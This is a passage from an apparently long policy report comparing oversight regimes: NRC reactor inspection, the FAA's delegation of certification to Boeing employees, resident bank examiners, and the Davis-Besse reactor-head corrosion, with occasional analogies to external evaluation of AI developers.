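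Crowell and Marzano had the stronger argument. If no plant had triggered the rule for ten years, dropping it saves hardly any inspection. Three white findings of 9 in a million each add up to 27 in a million. A single finding of that size would be yellow, but the three together now leave the plant in column 2. The NRC can depart from the matrix in such a case, but its executive director for operations must approve, whereas the old rule would have applied automatically.

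The staff had first planned to expand the performance indicators and then cut inspection in areas that the new indicators covered. They dropped the broad revision of the indicators after the industry said that the NRC already had access to enough plant data, but went ahead with the cuts. Herrera recorded that in April 2025 the Commission suspended parts of the ROP's annual self-assessment for 2024 and 2025 because Congress had required a similar review. House Democrats had protested an earlier proposal to loosen the process, in 2019, and Power Technology quoted their letter as warning against "cutting corners". The staff later retracted that proposal.

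### How well the colours detect decline

When nearly every finding is green and nearly every reactor is in column 1, the ratings do little to separate a well-run plant from a mediocre one. The NRC replies that the results reflect real improvement, and that licensees must correct violations whatever their colour. But the modifications that King credited with much of the improvement also make the ratings harder to interpret, because they reduce the risk from any given equipment failure. If a plant installs another backup pump, it becomes safer, but neglecting the first pump will also get a milder colour. The colour measures how much danger a lapse caused, which can be low even at a badly run plant.

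The number of green findings depends partly on the inspectors, so it is a less precise gauge than it might seem. NRC regions differed widely in how many they recorded, most of all in 2013, and counts fell after the agency trained inspectors to apply the "more than minor" test consistently. Between 2015 and 2020, findings that inspectors had to look for fell much more steeply than those revealed by equipment failures. The pandemic explains the low point in 2020, but not the whole decline. The NRC hopes the new test will reduce this variation. It also expects fewer green findings, according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026), so outsiders will have less information for comparing plants.

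Safety culture is harder still to rate, because risk models have no good way to represent a workforce that has stopped reporting problems. The ROP assesses it indirectly, by recording whether a finding reflects weaknesses in human performance, in how the plant identifies and resolves problems, or in employees' freedom to raise concerns. Twenty findings within a year that involve human performance, or twelve that involve identifying and resolving problems, make a "cross-cutting theme". If the theme persists for three assessments in a row, the NRC declares a cross-cutting issue and follows it up, though neither themes nor issues change the plant's column. For employees' freedom to raise concerns, one finding that affects several people can be enough for a theme, but the NRC allows longer for correction.

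Evidence suggests that these themes give useful warning. An NRC review in 2020 found that plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to leave column 1 within the next year, and nearly twice as likely to have an event that could have led towards a serious accident. Yet the NRC has declared only two cross-cutting issues since 2015, when it raised the thresholds. Gavrilas reported that the earlier threshold of four similar findings in a year would have produced 89 instances of a theme. Half of them lasted for only one assessment, which she took as a sign that licensees were correcting the problems themselves. That is a fair reason not to escalate every theme, but it does little to justify ignoring so many, given the review's results.

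The Commission kept the programme but cut the 23 categories of weakness to the three broad areas, which should reduce arguments over labels. Crowell and David Wright, then the chairman, opposed this. A theme depends on a count of findings, so it will become harder to reach as inspectors record fewer green ones. In its January 2026 decision, the Commission told the staff to re-evaluate the thresholds. Until the thresholds change, a resident who suspects that people at a plant have become afraid to speak up can investigate and tell the regional office, but the suspicion will not trigger a response under the matrix.

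Licensees can also contest a serious rating for months. They have the money and engineers to do so, and they always push the NRC towards a less serious colour. Some of these disputes are worthwhile, since the licensee may know things about its equipment that the analyst's model leaves out. To limit the delay, the NRC requires its staff to decide on the best information available rather than wait indefinitely for more, and it counts a final colour in the matrix while the licensee appeals. The agency also backdates the colour, usually to the quarter in which inspectors presented the problem to the licensee. This keeps the record accurate, but the supplemental inspection may still start long after the fault that prompted it.

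## How the FAA delegates certification to manufacturers' employees

The NRC's residents inspect plants that already have a licence, whereas an airliner needs the FAA's approval before it can carry passengers. Federal agencies have relied on private individuals to help examine and test aircraft since the 1920s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021). In the 1940s the government began to appoint designees, including engineers and inspectors employed by manufacturers, who could issue some approvals themselves. The FAA has continued the practice since its creation in 1958.

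Boeing's designees worked on the 707 in the 1950s, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). The Transportation Secretary had set up this committee of aviation experts to review aircraft certification after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. By the 1980s the FAA was authorising organisations as well as individuals, and Boeing used two of the early schemes for organisations to certify a version of the 777.

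In January 2004 the FAA proposed a broader scheme in *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Procedures*. It wanted to let organisations handle more kinds of approval and to speed up the work by standardising it. The FAA had asked for the industry's views, and an advisory committee recommended such a programme in 1998. The FAA adopted the ODA rule in October 2005, and Boeing moved to it in 2009. Few companies have as much delegated authority as Boeing. In March 2021 only 13 of the about 1,600 manufacturers the FAA oversaw could certify their own designs under an ODA.

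### The law and the reasons for delegating

Section 44702 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code allows the FAA Administrator to delegate the examination, testing and inspection that a certificate requires, and even the issuing of the certificate. The Administrator can withdraw a delegation at any time and for any reason, and can reverse a designee's unreasonable decisions.

Title 14, Part 183 of the Code of Federal Regulations allows both individuals and organisations to represent the FAA Administrator. A company applying for an ODA must list the functions it wants to perform and submit a procedures manual, and the FAA may grant the request only if there is a need for the delegation. The section *Responsibilities of an ODA Holder* requires the company to give members of its ODA unit enough authority to do their work and to protect them from conflicting duties and other interference.

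Supporters of delegation usually first cite the FAA's workload. The Special Committee counted about 7,500 designees in 2020, compared with about 1,340 staff in the FAA's certification service, and concluded that the service could not do all the work itself. Designees take the routine tasks, which leaves FAA engineers more time for new technology and the riskiest parts of a design. This is a good argument for delegating under the present budget, but Congress could pay for more engineers.

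Expertise is harder to buy, because FAA employees, who often come from industry, can lose touch with the latest techniques over time, while designees use them every day. Similarly, the people who know a new frontier AI model best usually work for its developer. But the need for expertise does not settle who should manage the experts. For example, an individual designee can be an independent consultant, so the FAA can use that person's knowledge without making the manufacturer their boss.

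The remaining reason for delegating is to save time, which saves manufacturers money. *Aircraft Certification “Transformation”* (2019), a report by unions representing FAA staff, describes the reasons managers gave when the unions asked why the agency wanted to delegate more. They were pressure from Congress, a lack of resources, and the industry's concern about having the FAA in the "critical path", the chain of tasks that determines when a project can finish. None of these reasons concerns safety. Congress went furthest in 2018, when it ordered the FAA to "delegate fully" every function in a company's approved manual unless an inspection or investigation showed that safety required a limit.

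### What changed when the company got its own unit

Many individual designees already worked for the manufacturer whose products they approved, so that conflict of interest existed before the ODA. The ODA changed who supervised them. An individual designee deals with an FAA adviser in the normal course of a project. The adviser watches some of the work, reads the paperwork and rates the designee as satisfactory, unsatisfactory or in need of improvement. Under an ODA, the company supervises its unit members, and a team of FAA specialists supervises the unit.

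| | Individual designee | ODA unit member before the 2020 reforms | ODA unit member since the reforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the person | The FAA | The company, under procedures the FAA has approved | The company nominates; the FAA approves |
| Who supervises the work | An FAA adviser | The company's ODA unit, which an FAA team audits | The company's ODA unit and the FAA team; at makers of large airliners and their engines, FAA advisers as well |

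An administrator inside the company runs the unit. According to *Organization Designation Authorization*, a guide by the law firm Adams and Reese, the administrator must have the authority to act in the FAA's interest. The administrator must also report to a manager senior enough to keep other parts of the company from putting undue pressure on the unit. The unit's protection therefore depends on the company's own executives, who also want the aircraft finished.

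This arrangement lets the FAA audit one set of procedures instead of following hundreds of people separately, and hold the company responsible when the procedures fail. But the FAA loses some of what an adviser learns from regular contact, such as which designees are careful and which tend to give way. If a designee under the older system thought a test was inadequate and the project's engineers disagreed, the designee would naturally take the question to the FAA adviser. A member of an ODA unit is more likely to take it to a company manager first, and the FAA may never hear of it.

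The FAA maintains that while designees perform delegated work, they are legally distinct from their employers and act independently of them. But section 44736 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code defines an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) unit as people who perform that work "under the supervision of" the company.

### One finding, from plan to certificate

Suppose a manufacturer wants to fit a longer nose landing gear strut to an existing airliner, as Boeing did on the 737 MAX, and must show that the strut is strong enough. The company and the FAA first agree on the certification basis, the list of rules the design must meet. Unchanged parts can usually stay under the rules that applied to the original aircraft. If the design has a novel feature that no existing rule covers, the FAA writes a special condition for it.

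The company then writes a certification plan. For each rule, the plan states how the company will show compliance, by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. It also lists which tasks the FAA will do and which it will leave to the ODA unit. A large project has many plans, and the MAX had 93.

The FAA decides which findings to keep for its own engineers based on how dangerous a mistake would be and how much it trusts the company's way of catching mistakes. A finding about a conventional strut from an experienced manufacturer is a good candidate for delegation. The FAA always keeps some decisions, such as granting exemptions, setting special conditions or approving unproven technology.

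On the MAX, the FAA at first retained 58 of the 93 plans (62%) and 67 of the 129 plans for certification flight tests. It delegated more of them as it became comfortable with the design, which the Special Committee called typical of large projects. The initial 62% therefore overstates how much of the work stayed with the FAA.

This decision is probably the weakest point in the process, because it depends heavily on what the company tells the FAA early on. The FAA makes its own assessment, but if the company presents a feature as a small variation on an old one, the FAA has less reason to keep the review of it in-house. In 2020 the Special Committee noted that no regulation required manufacturers to disclose their design assumptions, although in practice the important ones came up when the FAA reviewed the plans.

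Suppose the FAA delegates certification of the strut. Before the test, an inspector checks that the strut on the test rig matches the drawings and that the rig is set up correctly, since a good result from the wrong part would be useless. The company's engineers then run the test, perhaps with a unit member watching, and write a report in which they argue that the strut complies.

The unit member reads the report and decides whether it shows compliance. Certification engineers distinguish between showing compliance, which is always the applicant's job, and finding compliance, which is the FAA's. The unit member makes the finding for the FAA, based on a report by colleagues at the same company. If the report doesn't show compliance, the unit member can withhold the finding, and those colleagues have to do more analysis or repeat the test.

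Once the remaining findings and the FAA's own flight tests are complete, the company signs a statement that the design meets all the rules. A final board confirms that every part of the plan has been finished, and the FAA issues a type certificate for the design. A manufacturer also needs a production certificate, which covers its factories and quality system. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate confirming that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Boeing's unit can do work towards all three kinds of certificate.

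The FAA might never look at the strut report. When the committee described the system in 2020, the FAA's team audited each ODA in detail every two years, reviewed the unit's work in each specialty every year, and read letters announcing the company's new projects. The letters give the FAA a chance to step in before the unit does the work. The audits and reviews sample work the unit has already done, so the FAA may discover a poor finding only after the design has advanced.

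### How many people oversee the unit

Boeing had 1,399 unit members at the start of 2020, 1,004 in engineering and 395 in manufacturing. The number was still above 1,000, according to a 2024 report cited in Aviación al Día's *FAA extends program allowing Boeing to perform certain tasks on behalf of agency* (2025). The FAA's Seattle certification office, which mainly oversees Boeing's airliner business, had about 40 staff in 2021, or one for roughly every 35 unit members.

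That ratio is approximate because the two counts are more than a year apart and other FAA offices lend the team test pilots and specialists in production, maintenance and pilot training. Even so, 40 people cannot repeat the work of 1,399, and the FAA does not intend them to. The team checks whether the unit's procedures work and examines selected findings, whereas an NRC resident inspects equipment such as pumps in person.

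It is unclear how many staff the FAA needs to oversee ODAs. In a 2015 audit, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency had no comprehensive method for working this out, and that companies' ODA staff did much of the certification work at suppliers' factories with little or no FAA oversight. In 2020 Congress authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and retain engineers, software experts and other specialists.

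### The reforms of 2020

That money was part of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, after the MAX crashes. The Act repealed the 2018 instruction to delegate fully but left the ODA system in place.

Since January 2022, companies that design aircraft or their parts have had to submit each new member of the units that do certification work on the FAA's behalf to the agency for approval. The FAA has 30 days to accept or reject a nominee. Section 44741 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code lists what it must consider, including technical skill, knowledge of the rules, good character and any recent record of serious violations. The FAA can let a nominee start work during the 30 days, but if it then rejects the person, it must review every decision they made. The law forbids the FAA to delegate this approval to the companies. It also required a review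 of existing unit members at airliner manufacturers.

Approval helps keep unqualified people out of a unit, but it offers less protection to qualified members who come under pressure later. The Act addresses their situation separately. It requires the FAA to assign its own safety advisers to the members who make compliance findings at manufacturers of large airliners and their engines. The advisers stay in regular contact with these members and monitor their work. Neither the company nor the FAA may stop a unit member from talking to FAA staff. These provisions restore part of the direct relationship that individual designees had with the FAA, but the company remains in charge of the unit.

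The Act also made it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work. The ODA rule already required companies to prevent interference, but a supervisor who interferes now personally faces a civil penalty. The U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* covers "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats, that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to influence the unit member improperly. It also covers other duties that conflict with the unit member's delegated work.

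This definition covers a manager who shouts at a unit member for refusing to sign, but probably not one who mentions in every meeting that the programme is late or quietly passes over a stubborn unit member for promotion. The reporting route also has a weakness, because unit members must report interference to an office within the company, which investigates and then informs the FAA. A unit member who distrusts that office can still call the FAA directly. The FAA's *N 8100.17*, a notice on carrying out these rules, requires the company's manual to explain how the company will monitor, investigate and correct interference. A 2024 law also added annual ethics training for unit members, according to the U.S. Code (*49 U.S.C. Chapter 447*).

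The Act restricts the delegation of safety-critical work but does not reserve all safety-critical findings for government engineers. The restriction covers any airliner feature whose failure, alone or combined with other failures, could have hazardous or catastrophic results. Before delegating a compliance finding or the review of a safety assessment for such a feature, the FAA must validate the underlying assumptions about human behaviour, such as how quickly pilots will react to a fault. It can skip this step if it considers the task routine.

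Another provision addresses the FAA's dependence on what companies choose to tell it. Airliner manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about a design, including how certain automated systems work and can fail, and keep the disclosure up to date. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. That is small compared with the cost of delaying an airliner, so the provision may matter more because it makes clear what the FAA is entitled to know.

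The Act also stopped the FAA from rewarding its employees for meeting certification deadlines, and it bars anyone who worked for a manufacturer within the past year from supervising the FAA's oversight of that company. It requires only one audit of each ODA unit every seven years, although the Special Committee had described a two-year cycle.

Delegation has since begun to expand again. In November 2025, the National Business Aviation Association reported that a revised FAA order had extended ODAs to some certification of aviation personnel (NBAA, 2025).

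### Boeing's delegation in late 2026

Boeing still has its ODA. When the authorisation came up for renewal in May 2022, the FAA extended it for three years instead of the standard five, which Boeing had requested. A letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee quotes Ian Won, the FAA manager responsible, who wanted to use those years to assess improvements in areas such as interference, independence and how promptly Boeing corrected problems. The FAA also required that ODA unit members be able to work without interference from management, Aviación al Día reported.

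In May 2025, sixteen months after a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, the FAA renewed Boeing's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) for another three years. The new term began on 1 June 2025, so the next renewal decision is due by the end of May 2028.

The FAA has also withdrawn and later restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for two aircraft types. Boeing lost this authority for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production quality problems. FAA inspectors issued the certificates instead. On 29 September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing them for some aircraft of both types, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). The FAA then announced that Boeing could issue the certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

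The FAA based that decision on eight months of data, in which it found comparable production quality whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. Alternating the weeks was a sensible way to compare them, because both certified the same types of aircraft during the same months. But the announcement gives no figures, and Boeing's staff knew the FAA was watching the results. The trial also covered only the last step of production, so it provides no evidence on whether unit members judge a new design well, which was the central question after the MAX crashes.

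The FAA also argues that having Boeing issue the certificates lets FAA inspectors spend more time watching critical stages of assembly, when a mechanic's mistake is still visible. A check on a finished aircraft can easily miss a fault behind a panel, so this could be a real improvement if the inspectors do spend that time on the factory floor.

These episodes suggest that the FAA can take over a well-defined task when it has lost confidence in a company, as it did when it issued the MAX certificates itself for about six years. Taking over all the delegated work would be much harder. The Administrator could legally end Boeing's ODA at any time, but the FAA would then have to find other people to do the work of more than 1,000 unit members or let Boeing's certification projects stall, as Boeing's managers presumably know.

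## How resident bank examiners work

The FAA relies on Boeing's employees partly because it has too few people to do the work itself. Bank supervisors send their own staff, and have stationed dozens of examiners at the largest American banks. Anthropic has compared the outside evaluators in its offices to these examiners.

### The power to examine

The legal basis for the OCC's examinations is 12 U.S.C. 481, *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies*. The statute lets the Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the OCC, send examiners to a national bank as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary. Examiners can make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. The statute doesn't list permitted subjects, so a bank has little room to argue that a document is out of scope.

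The OCC keeps permanent teams of examiners at banks under its own policy, which a Comptroller can change. Section 481 doesn't mention resident examiners, though another law requires a full on-site examination of each large bank every year. Banks above the $500 billion threshold and banks with a foreign parent have permanent teams, according to the OCC's *Large and Global Financial Institutions*.

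An examiner-in-charge leads the team at each large bank. These teams are far bigger than the pair of residents at a nuclear plant. In 2012 Thomas Curry, then Comptroller of the Currency, told the Senate that about 65 OCC examiners worked on site at JPMorgan Chase. The OCC had about 720 examiners for its largest banks in March 2018, according to GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019). That is nearly five times the number of NRC residents.

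The OCC had many examiners at JPMorgan but was still embarrassed in 2012, when the bank lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. Senate investigators found that the bank had left details of the portfolio out of its routine reports to the OCC. Even examiners who work on site depend heavily on the bank's own reports.

### Two supervisors in one bank

A large American banking group usually consists of a holding company and the banks it owns. The OCC supervises the national banks. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, supervises the holding company and any state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. JPMorgan therefore deals with both agencies. The Fed's examiners mostly work for its regional Reserve Banks, under policies that its Board sets in Washington.

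The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 directs the Fed to rely as fully as possible on the work of a bank's main supervisor. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) therefore instructs Fed staff not to examine a holding company's national bank themselves unless they cannot reasonably rely on the OCC's work, for example because the OCC withholds information. Wanting to do the examination differently is not a sufficient reason. This policy spares banks from answering the same questions twice, but it also removes a second opinion that might have exposed a captured examiner.

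### From monitoring to a formal order

Between examinations, the team reads the bank's risk reports and internal audits and meets its managers. The OCC's *Large Bank Supervision* (2018), the handbook for this work, divides a bank's risks into categories such as credit, liquidity and operational risk. For most of them, examiners separately assess how much risk the bank is taking and how well it manages that risk.

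When something needs a closer look, the team does a targeted examination. Suppose the bank has been lending heavily against office buildings. Examiners pull a sample of loan files, check whether the bank has graded the loans honestly, and ask how it valued the buildings and what would happen if rents fell. According to GAO (2019), other OCC staff review the final conclusions before the bank receives them.

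Examiners also rate the bank under a system called CAMELS, which covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They score each part, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A poor score can make it harder for the bank to expand, for instance by buying a competitor.

If the examination finds a problem, the OCC can respond in several ways. The standards below come from a rule the OCC issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The rule took effect on 2 November 2026, and the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) summarises it.

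| Response | When the OCC can use it | What the bank must do | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | A weakness too small for a matter requiring attention | Nothing | No |
| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | An imprudent practice that has caused, or could reasonably be expected to cause, material financial harm; or a violation of banking law | Correct the problem, or risk stronger action | No |
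| Formal order | An imprudent practice that has caused, or is likely to cause, material financial harm; or other legal grounds, such as a violation of law | Obey; the agency can enforce the order in court | Normally yes |

A matter requiring attention (MRA) is the usual written demand for correction. If the bank doesn't act, or the problem is serious enough, the OCC can issue a cease-and-desist order. It can issue a temporary order immediately if waiting for the full proceedings might ruin the bank. It can also impose daily fines, and the FDIC can end the bank's deposit insurance, as the two agencies described in the Federal Register (2026).

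Formal orders can impose major limits on how a bank runs its business. In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Fed barred the bank's parent company from growing until it improved its governance. The limit lasted seven years. The Fed did not have to prove that any particular new loan or branch was dangerous, so the case is a useful precedent for anyone who wants to slow an AI developer whose management has not kept up with its technology.

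### Why the public rarely sees the findings

Ratings, examination reports and MRAs are confidential supervisory information. They belong to the supervisor even when they are in the bank's files, and the bank may not publish its own rating, even a good one. The Freedom of Information Act exempts them from disclosure. The main reason for the secrecy is that news of a bad rating could cause depositors to withdraw their money and bring down a bank that might have recovered. Secrecy may also make managers more candid with examiners.

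Because examiners' findings are confidential, outsiders usually learn of them only after something has gone wrong. Depositors could not see the letters examiners had sent to Silicon Valley Bank until the Fed released them after the bank collapsed in March 2023. The Fed's own review found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

GAO found in 2019 that the OCC required its teams to delete drafts of key documents and did not require them to record the internal discussions behind major decisions. GAO thought this made supervision more vulnerable to capture, since even a reviewer with access to the files could not see whether someone had softened a finding.

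The OCC has become more open about its procedures. In August 2026 it published its internal manual on MRAs for the first time (Jones Day, *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency*, 2026). The same month it proposed letting banks share confidential information in routine business matters without asking first. Comptroller Gould's *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026) described this proposal as removing needless bureaucracy. Neither change makes public what examiners found at a particular bank.

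### Rotation, gifts, jobs and fees

The OCC moves the lead examiner at a large bank to a different bank every five years, while the NRC's limit is seven. The Fed has a policy similar to the OCC's. *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the FDIC did not require the case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate, and that GAO raised the matter again in June 2026.

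Sections 212 and 213 of Title 18 make it a crime for a bank to give a loan or gift to an examiner who examines it, and for the examiner to accept one. The penalty can include a year in prison. Congress made exceptions for credit cards and for mortgages on an examiner's main home, if the examiner qualifies like any other customer and gets no better terms. The OCC also reviews its examiners' financial disclosures.

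The one-year employment bar in 12 U.S.C. 1820(k) applies only to people who served as a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last twelve months in government. For a year after leaving, they may not take pay from that bank or its holding company as an employee, director or consultant. A violation can lead to a fine and an industry ban of up to five years. Because a senior examiner must have continuing, broad responsibility for the bank, a specialist who has spent years on its trading models may not be covered. Even the examiner-in-charge can join a competing bank immediately.

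The OCC charges banks assessments twice a year, based mainly on each bank's size. The money goes into the agency's general budget, which receives no congressional appropriations. A bank that dislikes its examiners can switch from a national charter to a state one, and the OCC then loses its fees. GAO listed the wish to attract and keep fee-paying banks as a source of capture. The Fed is less exposed to this risk because it pays for supervision out of its own earnings. It must charge the largest holding companies for the cost, but it passes that money to the Treasury.

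Gould lowered the OCC's assessment rates in 2026 and, in *Statement of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026), told Congress that the agency was "open for business again" for new charters. This suggests that the agency cares how attractive its charter is, though it doesn't show that the OCC has been lenient with anyone. An AI developer that chooses its own evaluators has more leverage over them than any bank has over its examiners, because the developer can replace them without changing its legal status.

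### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the Fed told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, those that could seriously damage a bank's finances, and to spend less time on procedures and paperwork. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said this would sharpen supervision, not narrow it (Federal Reserve, 2025). She also planned to cut the staff of the Board's supervision and regulation division by roughly 30%, according to Bloomberg's *Fed Says Bank Supervisors Should Focus on Material Risk in Exams* (2025). Michael Barr, a Fed governor and Bowman's predecessor, cautioned against narrowing oversight (Orrick, 2025).

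The OCC and FDIC then wrote a similar approach into their 2026 rule. The Fed did not join them but had adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). Supporters argued that too many findings concerned non-financial matters and that bank employees were spending more and more time satisfying examiners. Opponents replied that weak policies and procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies rejected this as inconsistent with their experience, and in the Federal Register they cited the bank failures of 2023 as a reason to focus on financial risk.

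Silicon Valley Bank's failure supports both sides. The bank failed because of interest-rate losses and a rush of withdrawals, both clearly financial risks. But its poor risk management was visible before most of the damage was done, and an examiner who must first show likely financial harm may have to wait. The agencies partly allowed for this by writing the rule so that the bigger and more complex the bank, the less harm it requires before they can act.

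The Fed's instructions go further in limiting what examiners do after they find a problem. If a bank's internal audit department confirms that the bank has fixed it, examiners should normally accept that and close the matter without testing whether the fix lasts. A bank that finds its own deficiency and promptly starts correcting it will usually receive a non-binding observation, much as the NRC no longer counts white findings that licensees identify themselves. Guynn and Williams also stopped most horizontal reviews, in which examiners compare how several large banks handle the same risk, and encouraged banks to report supervisors who depart from the new principles. Such reporting gives banks a remedy against unreasonable examiners, but it may also discourage examiners from raising well-founded suspicions when they have little proof.

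In *One Year Accomplishments* (2026), Gould also promised to make some OCC supervision more demanding, with more direct checks of large banks' balance sheets and shorter deadlines for fixing problems. The agency is meanwhile reviewing old criticisms and enforcement actions against its new standard. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop the higher threshold for criticizing banks, warning that it could hamper oversight of risks that AI creates.

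Supervisors have argued for years about whether examiners should be based at the banks they supervise. In 2013 a team of international regulators, whom Curry had asked to review the OCC, recommended moving resident examiners out of the biggest banks, American Banker reported. The OCC began to do so, but a later Comptroller, Joseph Otting, stopped the effort as impractical. Zacks' *OCC Stops Removal of In-House Examiners* cites the cost of separate offices and the burden of travel. Otting said rotating examiners also protected against capture. In September 2026 Gould announced limits on how many days examiners can spend at the banks they oversee, according to Sanneh (2026), in *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*. In June testimony, Gould had presented workday limits as a way to help community banks, and the OCC still describes its presence at the largest banks as continuous.

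Data security, however, favors on-site review. In July 2026 the regulators said they would restrict how they send and store banks' most sensitive information, partly by reviewing it on site (Sanneh 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that an AI evaluator working on site can examine sensitive systems under the developer's physical security.

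### How bank examination differs from nuclear inspection and aircraft certification

A nuclear inspector mostly checks a plant against a licensed design, so a valve usually has a right position. Bank examiners judge whether a loan is sound, or whether managers would notice and address a growing risk. AI developers resemble banks in this respect, since no regulator has licensed a design for training a model or for supervising thousands of AI agents. But judgements about management are easier to dispute than the position of a valve, and the 2026 rules make them harder to turn into binding demands unless the examiner can connect them to financial harm.

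The NRC publishes its inspection reports, so a journalist or a neighbour of a plant can see what the resident found and ask why it was rated green. Bank examination reports are confidential, which makes a lenient examiner hard to detect. The fear of bank runs is a serious reason for that secrecy, but it applies poorly to AI. A developer has to protect its model weights and keep its security flaws secret, and it might lose customers over a critical report, but it has no depositors who could withdraw their money overnight. Evaluators could publish their conclusions and keep the sensitive details confidential.

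Unlike a unit member at Boeing, a bank examiner does not approve products. Other OCC staff decide on charters and some mergers, but a bank can generally start selling a new kind of loan without an examiner's approval. The examiner's criticism may therefore come only after thousands of customers have the loan. Criticism after release may be too late for an AI model that could do serious harm in its first week.

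## Accident inquiry: the Davis-Besse reactor head

Outsiders can seldom find out what an examiner knew before a bank failed, because bank examination reports are confidential. Much more is public about what the NRC's resident inspectors knew at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Oak Harbor, Ohio, where acid ate a hole almost through the top of the reactor. Workers found the hole in March 2002, before it caused an accident. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called it the most serious safety issue at the country's commercial nuclear plants since Three Mile Island.

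### How a leak ate through six inches of steel

The reactor core sits in a steel vessel full of water at about 2,150 pounds per square inch, nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure. The vessel head is the lid, which workers unbolt and lift off to refuel. At Davis-Besse it was a dome of carbon steel 6.63 inches thick. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles, each about four inches across, ran through it so control rods could move in and out of the core.

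Operators dissolve boric acid in the water because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps them control the nuclear reaction. The acid corrodes carbon steel, so a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick protects the inside of the head, but the outside has no lining. When a nozzle cracks, water escapes, flashes to steam and leaves boric acid on top of the head.

Engineers at the NRC and in the industry expected these deposits to stay dry, and dry crystals do little harm to hot steel. Wet acid does far more damage. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, tests that simulated a nozzle leak produced corrosion of around four inches a year, fast enough to go through the head in about 20 months. A leak too small for the plant's instruments to measure could cause corrosion this fast. Some NRC staff knew about the tests,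 but most did not.

On 5 March 2002 workers were repairing a cracked nozzle. As they withdrew the cutting machine, the nozzle tipped to one side, which should have been impossible with more than six inches of steel around it. Next to it they found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that reached the lining. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, but over that area it alone had been holding back the reactor's coolant. If it had burst, coolant would have escaped through the hole, and the plant would have depended on its emergency pumps to keep the fuel from melting. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the task force's report, says the discovery happened "by chance".

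### Signs of a leak, 1998 to 2000

The first signs appeared elsewhere in the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. In late 1998 the plant's unexplained coolant leakage rose about tenfold. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, blamed a temporary change to the piping of some relief valves. Reversing the change in May 1999 reduced the leakage, but not to its old level.

| Sign | What FirstEnergy did | What the NRC knew |
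|---|---|---|
| Unexplained leakage of up to 0.8 gallons a minute, then 0.1 to 0.3 (the legal limit was 1) | Restored the relief-valve piping; made only routine searches for leaks during the 2000 refuelling | Five consecutive reports by the residents in 1999 covered the leakage or its effects |
| Boric acid on the building's air coolers | Washed them 28 times with the reactor running | Inspectors twice checked the radiation precautions for this work, but not why it was necessary |
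| Clogged filters in the radiation monitors, at worst needing replacement every day or two | Moved the sampling points, bypassed one filter and installed air cleaners | The residents reported rust in the filters and wrote that its source was unknown |
| Boric acid on the head at the refuellings of 1996, 1998 and 2000 | Removed some of it | The senior resident knew of it in 2000 |

The rust was probably the most important clue. A laboratory that analysed the filters in 1999 found iron oxide so fine that it had probably come from a very small steam leak. Nuclear Engineering International reported that FirstEnergy blamed the reddish colour on the coolers on corrosion of the coolers themselves. The company later acknowledged that its staff had recognised each of these problems but not their "collective significance".

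The radiation monitors, which were there partly to detect coolant leaks, kept clogging because coolant was leaking. In November 1999, at FirstEnergy's request, the NRC relaxed the rule that had required a prompt shutdown when too many of these monitors were out of service. The NRC manager who handled the request at headquarters did not know that acid and rust were clogging the monitors' filters. The resident inspectors could have told him, but nobody checked the monitors' condition as part of the review.

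When the plant shut down to refuel in April 2000, its staff found about 15 gallons of red and brown deposits that had come out through openings at the edge of the head. The plant's *Condition Report No 2000-0782* recorded the accumulation. On a video of the inspection, staff sound astonished and talk of "mountains" of boron. Workers washed the head with heated water for a day but left deposits near the centre, where the cavity was. One manager told the task force that the schedule had influenced the decision to stop cleaning. The company newsletter reported that the head was clean, and the plant's quality auditors praised the cleaning without looking at the head or the video.

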